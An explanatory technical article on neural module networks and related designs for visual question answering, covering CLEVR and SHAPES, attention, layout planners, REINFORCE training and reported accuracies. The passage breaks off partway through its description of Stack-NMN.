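# Neural module networks and their successors: fixed module inventories and longer reasoning chains

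## What does it take to answer a question in several steps?

A neural module network answers a question by assembling small trained neural networks, called modules, into a larger network made for that question. Each module does a single sub-task, such as finding the red things in a picture, and is reused in every question that involves that sub-task. A part of the system called the planner turns the question into a plan, also known as a layout or program, which lists the modules to use and how they connect. Designers usually fix the set of available modules, the module inventory, before training begins. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, instead replace the inventory with one general-purpose unit that their MAC network applies repeatedly. Researchers developed both designs in the hope that a network whose structure follows the steps of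 an answer will handle longer questions, and new arrangements of familiar steps, better than a network that maps the question and picture directly to an answer.

Researchers mostly tested these designs on visual question answering, the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) defined the general task and collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images, ranging from "How many bikes are there?" to "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?". Ten people answered each question, and a system earned full marks for an answer that at least three of them had given. Since 89% of the answers were single words, many later systems choose from a fixed list of possible answers.

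Counting the bikes takes more or less one look. To answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" about a picture with several cubes, a person has to find the cylinder, work out which objects are behind it, pick out the cube among those, and then name its color. The order matters because each operation uses the result of the one before, so a mistake about the cylinder can make every later result wrong. Each operation is a reasoning step, and the number of steps an answer needs is its chain length.

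### Image grids, soft attention and recurrent networks

Before any reasoning starts, the system has to turn the picture into numbers while keeping track of where things are. It does this with a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. The network's later layers hold a coarse grid, often 14 cells by 14, with one vector (a list of numbers) per cell. In *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015), each of the 196 cells holds 512 numbers describing a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

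Soft attention is a way of drawing information from the relevant cells without committing to any one of them. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, used it to write captions for images. A small network gives each cell *i* a score *e*, which depends on the cell's vector *a* and on what the system needs at that moment. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output *z* is the weighted average of the cells:

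$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i$$

If three cells score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights form an attention map, a grid showing how relevant each region of the picture is at that step. Every operation is smooth, so a slight change in any parameter changes the output only slightly. The network can therefore be trained by backpropagation, the standard method, which traces the error in an answer back through the network to work out how each parameter should change.

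Yang and colleagues ran attention more than once. They added the attention-weighted average of the image features from the first round to the question vector and used the sum as the query for a second round. For the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first round's attention covered the bicycle, the basket and its contents, and the second round's narrowed to the dogs. A third round did not improve results further on their datasets of everyday photographs. Their model is trained end to end, meaning that it learns from questions and answers alone, and it has no explicit layout.

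The question usually goes through a recurrent network, which reads it one word at a time and keeps a running vector called the hidden state. At each word, the network computes a new hidden state from that word and the old state, and the state after the last word represents the whole question. The common variety, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much old content to keep and how much new content to let in. Recurrent networks can also produce a sequence one symbol at a time, which is how some planners write out a program. *Visual Question Answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's later move to transformers and large vision-language models, but the first module networks and the MAC network use the earlier components.

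### CLEVR and its programs

When a system answers human questions about photographs, it is hard to tell whether it has worked through the steps. It may answer "What covers the ground?" correctly just by guessing "snow", because people tend to ask that about pictures with snow in them. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset built to prevent such guesses. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching.

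Every CLEVR image is a computer rendering of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, which come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Software also generates the questions, from 90 question families. Each family has one program template and, on average, four English phrasings of it. The generator fills in the blanks, discards questions that are ambiguous for the image, and evens out the answers within each family so that the wording alone reveals little about the answer. CLEVR has 853,554 distinct questions, compared with 244 in SHAPES, an earlier synthetic dataset. Its training set contains 70,000 images and 699,989 questions. There are 28 possible answers: the numbers from zero to ten, yes and no, and the names of the colours, shapes, sizes and materials.

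What makes CLEVR so useful for studying module networks is that every question comes with its own program, built from a small set of basic functions. CLEVR nests these functions inside one another. Laid out in the order in which they run, the functions for the cube behind the cylinder are:

```
scene → filter_shape[cylinder] → unique → relate[behind]
      → filter_shape[cube] → unique → query_color
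```

Each function takes the output of the one before it.

1. `scene` returns every object in the image.
2. `filter_shape(cylinder)` keeps the cylinders.
3. `unique` checks that exactly one object is left and passes it on.
4. `relate(behind)` returns all the objects behind it.
5. `filter_shape(cube)` keeps the cubes among them.
6. `unique` checks again for a single object.
7. `query_color` returns its colour.

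That makes seven steps, although `scene` and the two `unique` checks are little more than bookkeeping. The program gives the correct answer without any learning when it runs on the dataset's own record of what the image contains. Researchers can use this ground-truth program to train a planner, or give it directly to a system to test how well the rest of the system performs when the plan is right.

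The number of functions in a program can overstate how much reasoning a question requires for a particular picture. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the same question asked about a scene with one cylinder and two brown cubes. A system could ignore the cylinder and still answer "brown", using a program of only four functions. They call the shortest program that still gives the right answer the effective question. Among the systems they tested, accuracy on questions about an object's attributes fell as the effective question grew longer, but showed no relation to the length of the full program. Any test that sorts questions by program length alone can therefore misjudge how much reasoning they require, because some questions with long programs can be answered with short ones.

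A CLEVR score is easier to interpret alongside human accuracy and the accuracy of guessing without the image. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports human accuracy of 92.6%, based on a majority vote among three crowd workers on each of about 5,500 questions. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type, without looking at the image, scores 42.1%.

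### Learning from a reward when the choice is discrete

A planner that has to write such a program picks one function after another from a fixed list. Nudge its parameters slightly and the picks usually stay the same, so backpropagation has no gradient to send back through them. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the usual way around this, a family of methods called REINFORCE. The planner assigns probabilities to its options and samples a program *z*. The system runs the program and receives a reward *r*, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each parameter θ then changes by

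$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

where η sets the size of the change and *b* is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. Programs that earn more than the baseline become more probable, and programs that earn less become rarer. Williams proved that, on average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected reward. Single updates can stray a long way from that average, and He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, still describe the estimator as unbiased but often high in variance. A planner gets one verdict for a program of perhaps fifteen choices, with no hint as to which of them was wrong.

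### Longer chains and new combinations

Length generalisation means answering questions that need more steps than any seen in training. For example, "Are there more matte blocks in front of the small yellow cylinder than red rubber spheres left of the large red cylinder?" takes 20 steps in CLEVR's functions, with nine for the first count, ten for the second and one for the comparison. The kinds of step it uses, such as filtering, relating and counting, all occur in much shorter questions.

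In their 2017 paper, Johnson and colleagues tested this. They called a question short if the programs in its family averaged fewer than 16 functions and long otherwise, then trained models on the short questions and tested them on both kinds. All questions in a family share a program structure, so the long questions differ from the training set in structure as well as length, and either difference could cause a failure. The long questions' programs may also branch, as the one above does. Branching itself seems to make questions harder. In the 2016 tests, an end-to-end model with attention correctly answered 92% of attribute questions with two spatial relations in a single chain, but 74% of those with one relation on each of two branches.

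Recombination, which the literature calls systematic generalisation, means answering questions that combine known steps in ways not seen in training. These questions can be short. "Is there a cylinder made of the same material as the object left of the blue thing?" takes only eight functions. CLEVR's training questions contain many phrases like "left of the blue thing" and many like "the same size as the brown cube", but the generator never places a phrase of the first kind inside one of the second. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) builds seven tests from gaps like this one. CLEVR's generator cannot produce any of the questions in these tests, though a person who understood the training questions would hardly notice anything odd about them.

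CLEVR's standard test set measures neither ability. Its images are new, and only 17,335 of its 149,988 questions also occur word for word in training. But the same 90 families produced both sets, so each program structure in the test has an average of nearly 7,800 training questions. A system that had mastered only those 90 structures would score 100%, as would one that could carry out any program, so the score can't distinguish between them. This is why Bahdanau and colleagues were not reassured by the 97–99% that several models had reached on CLEVR.

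Changing only the images can produce a similar gap. In 2016 Johnson and colleagues trained models on a version of CLEVR where cubes came only in gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders only in the other four colours, then tested them with the two palettes swapped. This tests new pairings of shape and colour but leaves the reasoning steps unchanged. The end-to-end model with attention fell from 85% to 51% accuracy on questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder. Its accuracy stayed about the same for spheres, which came in all eight colours in both versions.

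## How does a neural module network assemble a network for each question?

"Is there a red shape above a circle?" and "What color is the shape right of a circle?" need different steps, but both require finding circles. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) build a separate network for each question and reuse the circle-finding part in both. The planner that lays out each network combines an existing grammatical parser with a few hand-written rules, and it does not learn. Each network takes the image and returns a probability for every possible answer.

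Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues released *Neural Module Networks* as a preprint in 2015 and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. In the CVPR version, they renamed the modules attend, re-attend and classify to find, transform and describe. The scores on photographs also changed.

### The five module types

A module's name has two parts, a type and an instance, as in `attend[red]`. The type determines the module's inputs, outputs and layers, and the instance determines its weights. `attend[red]` and `attend[dog]` therefore have the same structure but different weights, because one locates red things and the other locates dogs. Modules pass three kinds of data to one another: image features, attention maps, and labels, which are probability distributions over the answers.

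The table below lists the preprint's five module types. The layers come from the preprint's diagrams, which Gonzalez's Berkeley lecture *Neural Modular Networks* reproduces. The 2016 names come from Feng's Princeton course slides, *Neural Module Networks*.

| Type in 2015 | Name in 2016 | Input → output | Layers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend | find | image → attention | one convolution | `attend[dog]` marks the dogs |
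| re-attend | transform | attention → attention | fully connected layer and ReLU, twice | `re-attend[above]` moves the marked area up |
| combine | combine | two attentions → attention | stack the maps, convolution, ReLU | `combine[and]` keeps what both maps mark |
| classify | describe | image and attention → label | attention-weighted average, fully connected layer, softmax | `classify[color]` names the colour of the marked area |
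| measure | measure | attention → label | fully connected layer, ReLU, fully connected layer, softmax | `measure[is]` answers whether anything is marked |

In a fully connected layer every output depends on every input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Attend is the simplest type. Each instance *c* has one weight vector *w*, and the module multiplies it with the feature vector *a* of every image cell *i*:

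$$h_i = w_c \cdot a_i$$

A cell whose features match the weights gets a high number, and the numbers for all the cells form the attention map *h*. Re-attend takes only an attention map as input, not the image. It compresses the map into 32 numbers and expands those into a new map of the original size. Because every output cell can depend on every input cell, the module can learn to move attention upwards or, with `re-attend[not]`, away from whatever was marked.

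In ordinary soft attention, a softmax makes the weights add up to one, but Andreas and colleagues leave these maps unnormalised so that the measure module can use the total. Suppose `attend[light]` gives 0.9 to every cell containing a light and zero elsewhere. The total is then 2.7 for a picture with three lights, 0.9 for a picture with one, and zero for a picture with none. After a softmax, all three totals would be one, and the pictures would be much harder to tell apart from the map alone.

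Attend followed by classify is roughly the soft attention of earlier systems. Andreas and colleagues make a similar comparison with memory networks, an earlier design that looks up stored information in several rounds. Some memory networks amount to a chain of attend modules ending in classify, with the same chain for every question. Module networks vary the chain with the question and allow it to branch. However, they can't extend it past a label, because none of the five module types accepts a label as input. They must therefore process multiple pieces of information as attention maps before the last module.

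### From a sentence to a layout

The planner first runs the Stanford Parser on the question to produce a dependency parse, a tree of the grammatical relations between words, such as the relation between a verb and its subject. The parser also reduces words to their dictionary form, so *kites* and *kite* lead to the same module instance and each instance gets more training examples. The planner then keeps only the relations connected to the question word and drops words like *the* and *might*, which leaves a short symbolic expression. "What color is the truck?" becomes `color(truck)`, "What is standing in the field?" becomes `what(stand)`, and a question about whether a circle is next to a square becomes `is(circle, next-to(square))`.

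Fixed rules turn the expression into a layout:

- Every leaf, meaning an item with nothing nested inside it, becomes an attend module.
- Every inner node becomes a re-attend module if it has one argument and a combine module if it has two.
- The root becomes a measure module for yes/no questions and a classify module for all others.

So `color(truck)` becomes `classify[color](attend[truck])`. By the pattern of the question about the circle and the square, "Is there a red shape above a circle?" gives `is(red, above(circle))`, and Andreas and colleagues show this layout for it:

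```
measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

The stated rules don't quite produce this layout. The root has two arguments, but measure accepts only one map, so an extra `combine[and]` merges them. Counting questions are another exception. The preprint shows `measure[count](attend[light])` for a question that begins "how many", although the rule reserves measure for yes/no questions. The 2016 version treats "how many" as a special case in parsing, according to jasonguojz's (2020) reading notes, *Neural Module Networks*. For photographs, that version ends every layout with describe, the renamed classify, because that worked best even for questions about quantity.

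The two datasets in the preprint needed different layouts. On VQA, relatively simple layouts worked best, with at most four modules and no re-attend, so those networks have no module for moving attention from one object to another. Layouts for SHAPES, a synthetic dataset that Andreas and colleagues made for this work, have up to six modules and don't use classify, since all the answers are yes or no. The VQA training questions produced 1,995 module instances and 66,549 distinct layouts, while the SHAPES questions produced eight instances and 164 layouts.

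The modules work the same way however the layout is produced. Andreas and colleagues point out that the user of an image database could skip the parser and write a query such as `IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))` directly, and the trained modules would run it. The planner and the modules can therefore be tested separately.

### One question, module by module

In this example, a picture is divided into a three-by-three grid. A red square is in the top middle cell, and a green circle is directly below it in the centre. A blue square is to the left of the circle, and a red triangle is in the bottom left corner. The other cells are empty. The numbers below are invented, and the weights are simpler than those of a trained network.

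```
attend[red]     attend[circle]   re-attend[above]   combine[and]
0.1 0.9 0.0     0.0 0.2 0.0      0.1 0.9 0.0        0.0 0.8 0.0
0.1 0.1 0.0     0.1 0.9 0.0      0.1 0.0 0.1        0.0 0.0 0.0
0.8 0.0 0.1     0.1 0.0 0.1      0.0 0.0 0.0        0.0 0.0 0.0
```

1. `attend[red]` takes the image and gives high numbers to the red square (0.9) and the red triangle (0.8).
2. `attend[circle]` takes the image and gives 0.9 to the centre cell. The red square gets 0.2, a small mistake of the kind a learned detector makes.
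3. `re-attend[above]` takes the circle map and copies every row into the row above it. The 0.9 moves from the centre to the top middle cell, which now means "directly above a circle".
4. `combine[and]` takes the red map and the shifted map. In each cell it adds the two numbers, subtracts one, and replaces a negative result with zero. The top middle cell gets 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The red triangle gets 0.8 + 0 − 1, which becomes zero.
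5. `measure[is]` adds up the final map, which gives 0.8. It scores "yes" at 10 × 0.8 − 4 = 4 and "no" at 0, and softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.98 for "yes".

If the square were blue, `attend[red]` would give the top middle cell about 0.1. The combined map would then be zero everywhere, "yes" would score −4, and its probability would be 0.02.

Step 4 also shows how one module type can do several jobs. With the weights above, a convolution followed by ReLU computes an intersection. If it added the two maps without subtracting 1, it would mark everything that either map marks. If it subtracted the second map from the first, it would compute `combine[except]`.

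A weakness of this layout is that only the two attend modules receive the image. If `attend[circle]` had given the circle 0.5 instead of 0.9, the combined map would contain 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, "yes" would score 0, and "yes" and "no" would be equally likely. The three later modules receive only maps, so they can't use the image to correct the mistake. Longer layouts have more places where this can happen.

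### How the modules learn their jobs

The training data contain questions, images and answers, but no attention maps. No one tells `attend[circle]` where the circles are. Training looks for the weights θ that give the correct answers *y* the highest probability, given the question *w* and the image *x*:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(w,x,y)} \log p(y \mid w, x; \theta)$$

Because the parser has already chosen the layout, training involves no discrete choice, and backpropagation reaches every module without sampling or rewards.

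The names of the modules do not affect what they learn. Andreas and colleagues stress that before training, `combine[and]` does not compute an intersection and the cat detector does not detect cats. If someone swapped the words *cat* and *dog* in every layout before training, the module named dog would learn to find cats.

Sharing a module's weights across all the questions that mention it pushes the module towards its job. If training used only "Is there a red shape above a circle?", `attend[circle]` could learn to mark the cell above each circle, provided `re-attend[above]` learned to pass the map on unchanged. The answers would be right, but neither module would match its name. If training also included "Is a circle blue?", which has the layout `measure[is](combine[and](attend[circle], attend[blue]))`, marking the cell above the circle would lead to wrong answers, because no re-attend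 module stands between the circle map and the answer. Finding the circle itself works for both questions. Andreas and colleagues describe specialisation as "driven entirely by context" in the slides of a talk also titled *Neural Module Networks*.

A module therefore needs to be trained alongside a variety of other modules. If a word occurs in only one kind of layout, nothing prevents its module from learning part of what a neighbouring module is meant to do. The preprint's evidence that the modules specialised successfully is fairly thin. Andreas and colleagues report that the colour detectors and attention-shifting modules behave as expected on SHAPES, and they print example maps, but they do not measure how often a module's output matches its name.

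Because questions share modules, the weights for a common word change at almost every training step, while those for a rare word seldom do. Andreas and colleagues therefore used AdaDelta, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight separately, and found it substantially better than simple gradient descent. Questions with the same structure, such as "What color is the cat?" and "Where is the truck?", can be processed in one batch even though their modules differ. In the 2016 version, all words that occur fewer than ten times in the training data share a single module.

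### Results on SHAPES

Andreas and colleagues built the SHAPES dataset because questions about photographs rarely require more than one or two pieces of information. People also seldom ask questions that other objects in the picture make difficult, such as whether an image of a red house and a blue car contains a blue house. The dataset's images show simple arrangements of coloured shapes, and each of its 244 yes-or-no questions combines two to four attributes, object types or relations. The preprint gives the total as 15,616 images. The 2016 version, as jasonguojz reports it, describes these as question–image pairs, with 64 images for each question, and uses 14,592 pairs for training and 1,024 for testing.

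The image features came from LeNet, a small convolutional network trained together with the modules. In the preprint, the module network answered 90.6% of the test questions correctly, while always giving the more common answer scored 63.0%. The neural baseline, VIS+LSTM, scored 65.3%. It is an end-to-end model in which an LSTM processes the question together with one vector for the whole image. If the test set was the one described in 2016, it had 1,024 questions, and the module network got about 96 wrong.

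The baseline's overall accuracy of 65.3% is misleading, because it beat guessing only on questions that need four modules (71.9% against 64.4%). On questions that need five or six, it only matched guessing, at 62.5% and 61.7%. The module network scored between 85% and 92% for all three sizes. It also did no worse overall when Andreas and colleagues left the six-module questions out of training, an early result on length generalisation.

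VIS+LSTM was a weak baseline, though. It receives a single summary of the image that doesn't change with the question, so it can't look for the circle first and then above it. The talk slides of Andreas and colleagues include a stronger baseline, the stacked attention network of Yang and colleagues, which scored 76.5%. Attention without any layout therefore gets about halfway from guessing to the module network's score, and the remaining 14 points are a better estimate of what the question-specific structure contributes.

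SHAPES is also easy for the modules to learn. It has more than 14,000 training pairs for eight module instances, so each module gets thousands of examples, and the pictures contain nothing but shapes. Andreas and colleagues consider success on SHAPES necessary but by no means sufficient for robust visual question answering.

### Photographs and the question-reading LSTM

On photographs, the modules by themselves did badly. Andreas and colleagues took image features from VGG, a 16-layer network already trained to classify images, and tested on VQA. These are the preprint's accuracies, in per cent, on test-dev, the part of the test set meant for use during development:

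| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without the image | 48.8 | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 |
| VIS+LSTM | 53.7 | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Module network alone | 42.7 | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| Module network and LSTM | 54.8 | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 |

The module network alone scores 42.7%, lower than an LSTM given only the question. The full system therefore adds an LSTM that reads the whole question and makes its own prediction.

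Andreas and colleagues give two reasons for combining the module network's prediction with one from an LSTM that reads the question. First, the parser discards grammar that affects the answer. For example, "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" both become `what(fly)`, but the expected answers are *kite* and *kites*. Second, the module network has no good way to represent which answers are likely without the image. When the image is unclear, brown is a sensible guess for a bear's colour, but green is not.

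In the preprint, the final prediction is a geometric average of the modules' and the LSTM's probability distributions, with weights that depend on the question and the image. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that the modules give green 0.6 and brown 0.3 for a badly lit bear, while the LSTM gives green 0.05 and brown 0.8. The averages are √(0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17 for green and √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.49 for brown, so the system answers "brown". It would probably give the same answer if the bear were a green toy. The 2016 version merges the two parts earlier, by adding a vector computed from the LSTM's final state to the last module's output and passing the sum through further layers.

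Adding the LSTM to the module network raised accuracy by 12.1 points, and adding the module network to the LSTM raised it by 6.0, although the score for the LSTM alone comes from earlier work that used different code. The two parts seem to capture different information. On the "other" questions, which ask mostly about objects and their attributes, the module network scored 22.7% and the LSTM 26.6%, and together they reached 39.3%. On yes/no questions, the combination was slightly worse than the LSTM alone. Andreas and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the system had learned peculiarities of its training examples, and suggested redesigning the measure module.

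The full system beat VIS+LSTM, the best earlier result in the comparison, by about one point (54.8% against 53.7% on test-dev and 55.1% against 54.1% on the full test), far less than its 25-point gain on SHAPES. The follow-up paper, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), reports 58.6% on test-dev and 58.7% on the final test set for a later version. This gain has no single explanation because several things had changed, including the way of merging the LSTM, the choice of last module and the image features, which now included a version of VGG further trained on image captioning. The attention model of Yang and colleagues, which uses the same structure for every question, reached 58.7% and 58.9% on the same tests, so choosing a structure for each question gave no advantage over repeated attention on photographs.

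One explanation is that VQA's questions hardly need the structure. In the survey *Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) write that a lack of truly complex questions hides the potential of module networks, and they suspect that the VQA experiments used a restricted set of modules to avoid overfitting. But if people rarely ask such complex questions, a system for answering people's questions gains little from handling them. The parser was also least reliable on the questions where a good layout would have mattered most.

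### Errors in the parse

Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in the VQA training set by hand. The parser correctly analysed 80–90% of the questions that ask for a simple property of an object. Parses of more complicated questions were more likely to include irrelevant words, though the preprint gives no rate for them. For example, "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became `be(people, likely)` when it should have been `is(people, work)`. The resulting network locates people and whatever the module for *likely* has learned to mark, and training the other modules would not make it locate work.

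The wrong answers printed in the preprint come from different parts of the system:

| Question | Layout | Given (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| where does the tabby cat watch a horse eating hay? | `classify[where](attend[watch])` | pen (barn) |
| what material are the boxes made of? | `classify[material](attend[box])` | leather (cardboard) |
| is a red shape blue? | `measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], attend[blue]))` | yes (no) |

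In the question about the cat, the layout omits the cat, the horse and the hay, so the modules had little relevant information. Andreas and colleagues class "pen" as an answer that is plausible in advance but unrelated to the image. The other two layouts are correct, but the modules misidentified cardboard as leather in one case and found an overlap between red and blue in the other.

Planner errors are harder to repair than module errors in this design. Wu and colleagues call the parse a bottleneck because it fixes the network's structure and the system cannot recover from a parsing mistake. A badly parsed question still produces a training signal, but that signal changes only the weights of the modules and the LSTM, not the layout. Andreas and colleagues proposed learning the layouts and modules together, and their follow-up paper takes a step toward this by learning to choose among several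 candidate layouts. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) call off-the-shelf parsers brittle and train a planner that writes the layout itself.

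## How can the layout be learned instead of parsed?

In their 2016 follow-up, Andreas and colleagues still start from a parser, but hand-written rules now build several candidate layouts, instead of just one, from pieces of the parse. A small network learns which candidate to run. They call the system a dynamic neural module network.

One of their examples is "What cities are in Georgia?". The rules pick out every noun, verb and prepositional phrase that attaches directly to the question word or to a form of *to be*. Here *cities* becomes `find[city]`, and *in Georgia* becomes `relate[in]` applied to `lookup[Georgia]`, where `lookup` goes straight to a known database entry. The rules then form subsets of these pieces, join the pieces in each subset with an `and` module, and put one of two answering modules on top. The layout for the whole question, before the answering module, is:

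```
(and find[city] (relate[in] lookup[Georgia]))
```

A question typically yields between three and ten candidates. The network gives each candidate *z* a score for the question *x*:

$$s(z_i \mid x) = a^\top \sigma\big(B\,h(x) + C f(z_i) + d\big)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is an LSTM's summary of the question, *f*(*z*) lists the modules and words in the candidate, σ is ReLU, and *a*, *B*, *C* and *d* are learned. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system samples one candidate and runs only that one, because running a network over an image takes much more computation than scoring a candidate. It then updates the scorer with REINFORCE, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the reward, so training doesn't require correct layouts.

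The reranker improved modestly on the rule-based layouts, scoring 59.4% against 58.7% on VQA's final test set and 54.3% against 51.7% on GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about United States geography. The gain was larger, 42.9% against 35.7%, on a version of GeoQA that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", where choosing the right structure matters more.

Andreas and colleagues report no CLEVR score, and Johnson and colleagues found out why one would have been poor. They ran the 2016 parsing code, written for VQA questions, on ten random CLEVR training questions. For four of them the parser gave up and returned a default fragment, `(_what _thing)`, which contains nothing from the question. Most of the other parses lost something essential:

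| Question | Layout fragments |
|---|---|
| What material is the big purple cylinder? | `(material purple)`, `(material big)`, `(material (and purple big))` |
| Are there more small blue spheres than tiny green things? | `(is blue)`, `(is sphere)`, `(is (and blue sphere))` |
| The tiny cube has what color? | `(_what _thing)` |

No fragment in the first row includes the cylinder, and no fragment in the second includes the green things. A reranker can only choose among the candidates it receives, so training it would not recover the missing objects. The rules also allow at most one conjunction per layout, which is too few for many CLEVR questions even when the parse is perfect.

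The parser was not the only problem. Hu and colleagues trained the original modules on layouts derived from CLEVR's own programs instead of a parser's output, and accuracy was only 72.1%.

### Imitating an expert, then searching

Hu and colleagues' End-to-End Module Networks (2017) has no parser at test time. Its planner uses one LSTM to read the question and another to write the layout one module at a time in reverse Polish notation, which puts each module after its inputs. For "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?", the layout `count(relocate(find()))` becomes the sequence `find`, `relocate`, `count`.

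The planner also decides which words each module works with. Instead of having separate weights for `find[red]` and `find[dog]`, the system has one `find` module and passes it a text vector, a weighted average of the question's word vectors *w*:

$$x_{txt}^{(m)} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{(m)} w_i$$

The weights α come from the planner's attention over the question when it outputs module *m*. This keeps the inventory down to twelve modules. Two of them, `and` and `or`, have no learned parameters and take the cell-by-cell minimum and maximum of two attention maps. `relocate`, the successor of re-attend, receives the image as well as a map, so it can use the visual features of the object it is moving away from.

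Training has to adjust the planner, which makes discrete choices, and the modules, which do not. Hu and colleagues sample one layout *l* per question, measure the answer's loss *L̃*, and combine two gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \big(\tilde L(l) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(l \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \tilde L(l)$$

The left-hand term is REINFORCE, with the loss in place of the reward and a running average *b* as the baseline. The right-hand term is ordinary backpropagation through the modules in the sampled layout.

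Trained from a random start, the planner and modules reached 69.0% on CLEVR, about the same as the 68.5% of a stacked attention model with no layout. On yes/no questions that compare an attribute of two objects, they scored between 49% and 54%, about what guessing would give. Early in training, the planner's layouts and the modules' outputs are both more or less random, so a wrong answer gives little indication of whether to change the planner or the modules.

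Hu and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They wrote rules that convert CLEVR's ground-truth programs into layouts for their twelve modules, and trained the planner to reproduce these expert layouts while the modules learned to answer. They then stopped using the expert layouts and continued training with the gradient above, which raised accuracy from 78.9% to 83.7%. Accuracy on questions that compare two objects' colours rose from 52.5% to 82.8%. In one example in the paper, the planner had learned to insert an extra `filter` before the comparison, which removed attention from the empty background. The expert layout was logically correct but did not suit these modules.

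### A program generator and one generic module

Johnson and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and made nearly the opposite choice about modules. Their planner, the program generator, is also a pair of LSTMs, but it writes CLEVR's functions directly and in prefix order, with each function before its inputs. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" becomes:

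```
query_color  unique  filter_shape[cube]  relate[behind]
unique  filter_shape[cylinder]  scene
```

Every function takes a fixed number of inputs, one or two, so the sequence determines the tree without brackets. If the generator stops too early, the system fills the gaps with `scene`, and if it writes too much, the system drops the surplus functions. A repaired program always runs, though it may answer a different question. For example, if the sequence above stopped after `relate[behind]`, the repaired program would look for a cube behind everything.

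The execution engine has a separate module for each function, all built to one of two generic designs. A module with one input *x* is a residual block, which adds a learned correction to its input:

$$\text{out} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x + \mathrm{conv}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{conv}(x)))\big)$$

A module with two inputs first merges them into one and then does the same. The modules pass along 128 numbers for each of the 196 image cells, while the earlier modules passed only one. Every output has the same shape as every input, so any valid program makes a working network. A comparison module can therefore take the outputs of two complete sub-programs as its inputs, which the original five module types did not allow. However, a stack of 128 grids is hard for a person to interpret.

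Training has three stages:

1. Train the program generator on a limited set of questions paired with ground-truth programs.
2. Freeze the generator and train the modules on all of CLEVR's questions and answers, using the generator's predicted programs.
3. Fine-tune both together with REINFORCE, using only questions and answers.

This training order deals with the circularity that hurt Hu and colleagues' system from a random start, because the modules begin learning only once the programs are mostly right. The system scored 88.6% on CLEVR with 9,000 ground-truth programs and 95.4% with 18,000. A version with all 700,000, which trains the two parts separately and skips the fine-tuning, reached 96.9%. Having fewer programs lowered accuracy most on number comparisons. On "less than" questions, which need two counts and therefore long programs, accuracy was 76.1% with 9,000 programs and 99.0%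 with all of them.

Johnson and colleagues stress that 18,000 programs are at most 4% of the roughly 450,000 distinct programs in CLEVR. But 18,000 programs also average 200 examples for each of the 90 question families, so the generator was probably trained on every program structure in the test. This makes the result weaker evidence of generalisation than the 4% figure suggests. When they held back the long families from training, the generator produced programs that were too short.

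A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct program either. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, found that with 9,000 training programs this system recovered only about half of the true ones. Some of the rest were long, wrong programs that happened to give the right answer. Exact matching can count an equivalent program as wrong, but the examples they print are plainly wrong.

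Better training can greatly reduce the number of ground-truth programs needed. *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Vedantam, Desai and colleagues, 2019) adds a network trained to reconstruct the question from the program. A program that leaves out something in the question, such as a cylinder, makes the question hard to reconstruct, so even questions without a ground-truth program help to train the planner. With 1,000 question–program pairs, the system scored 97.7% on the CLEVR test set, against 75.7% for Johnson and colleagues' procedure with the same pairs. Both scores are the best of 15 runs, which were selected from 20. The system also used a model of what programs look like, trained on all the programs in the training set without their matching questions, so it had more training data than the 1,000 pairs.

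### Mixing modules instead of choosing one

All of these planners choose one module at a time, so they need REINFORCE or example programs. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) avoids this choice. Its system, Stack-NMN, runs every module at every step and takes a weighted average of their results. This makes the whole system differentiable, so backpropagation can train the planner from answers alone.

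The planner, which they call the layout controller, takes a fixed number of steps. At step *t* it combines the question vector *q* with the text vector *c* from the previous step, and computes a weight for each module in the inventory:

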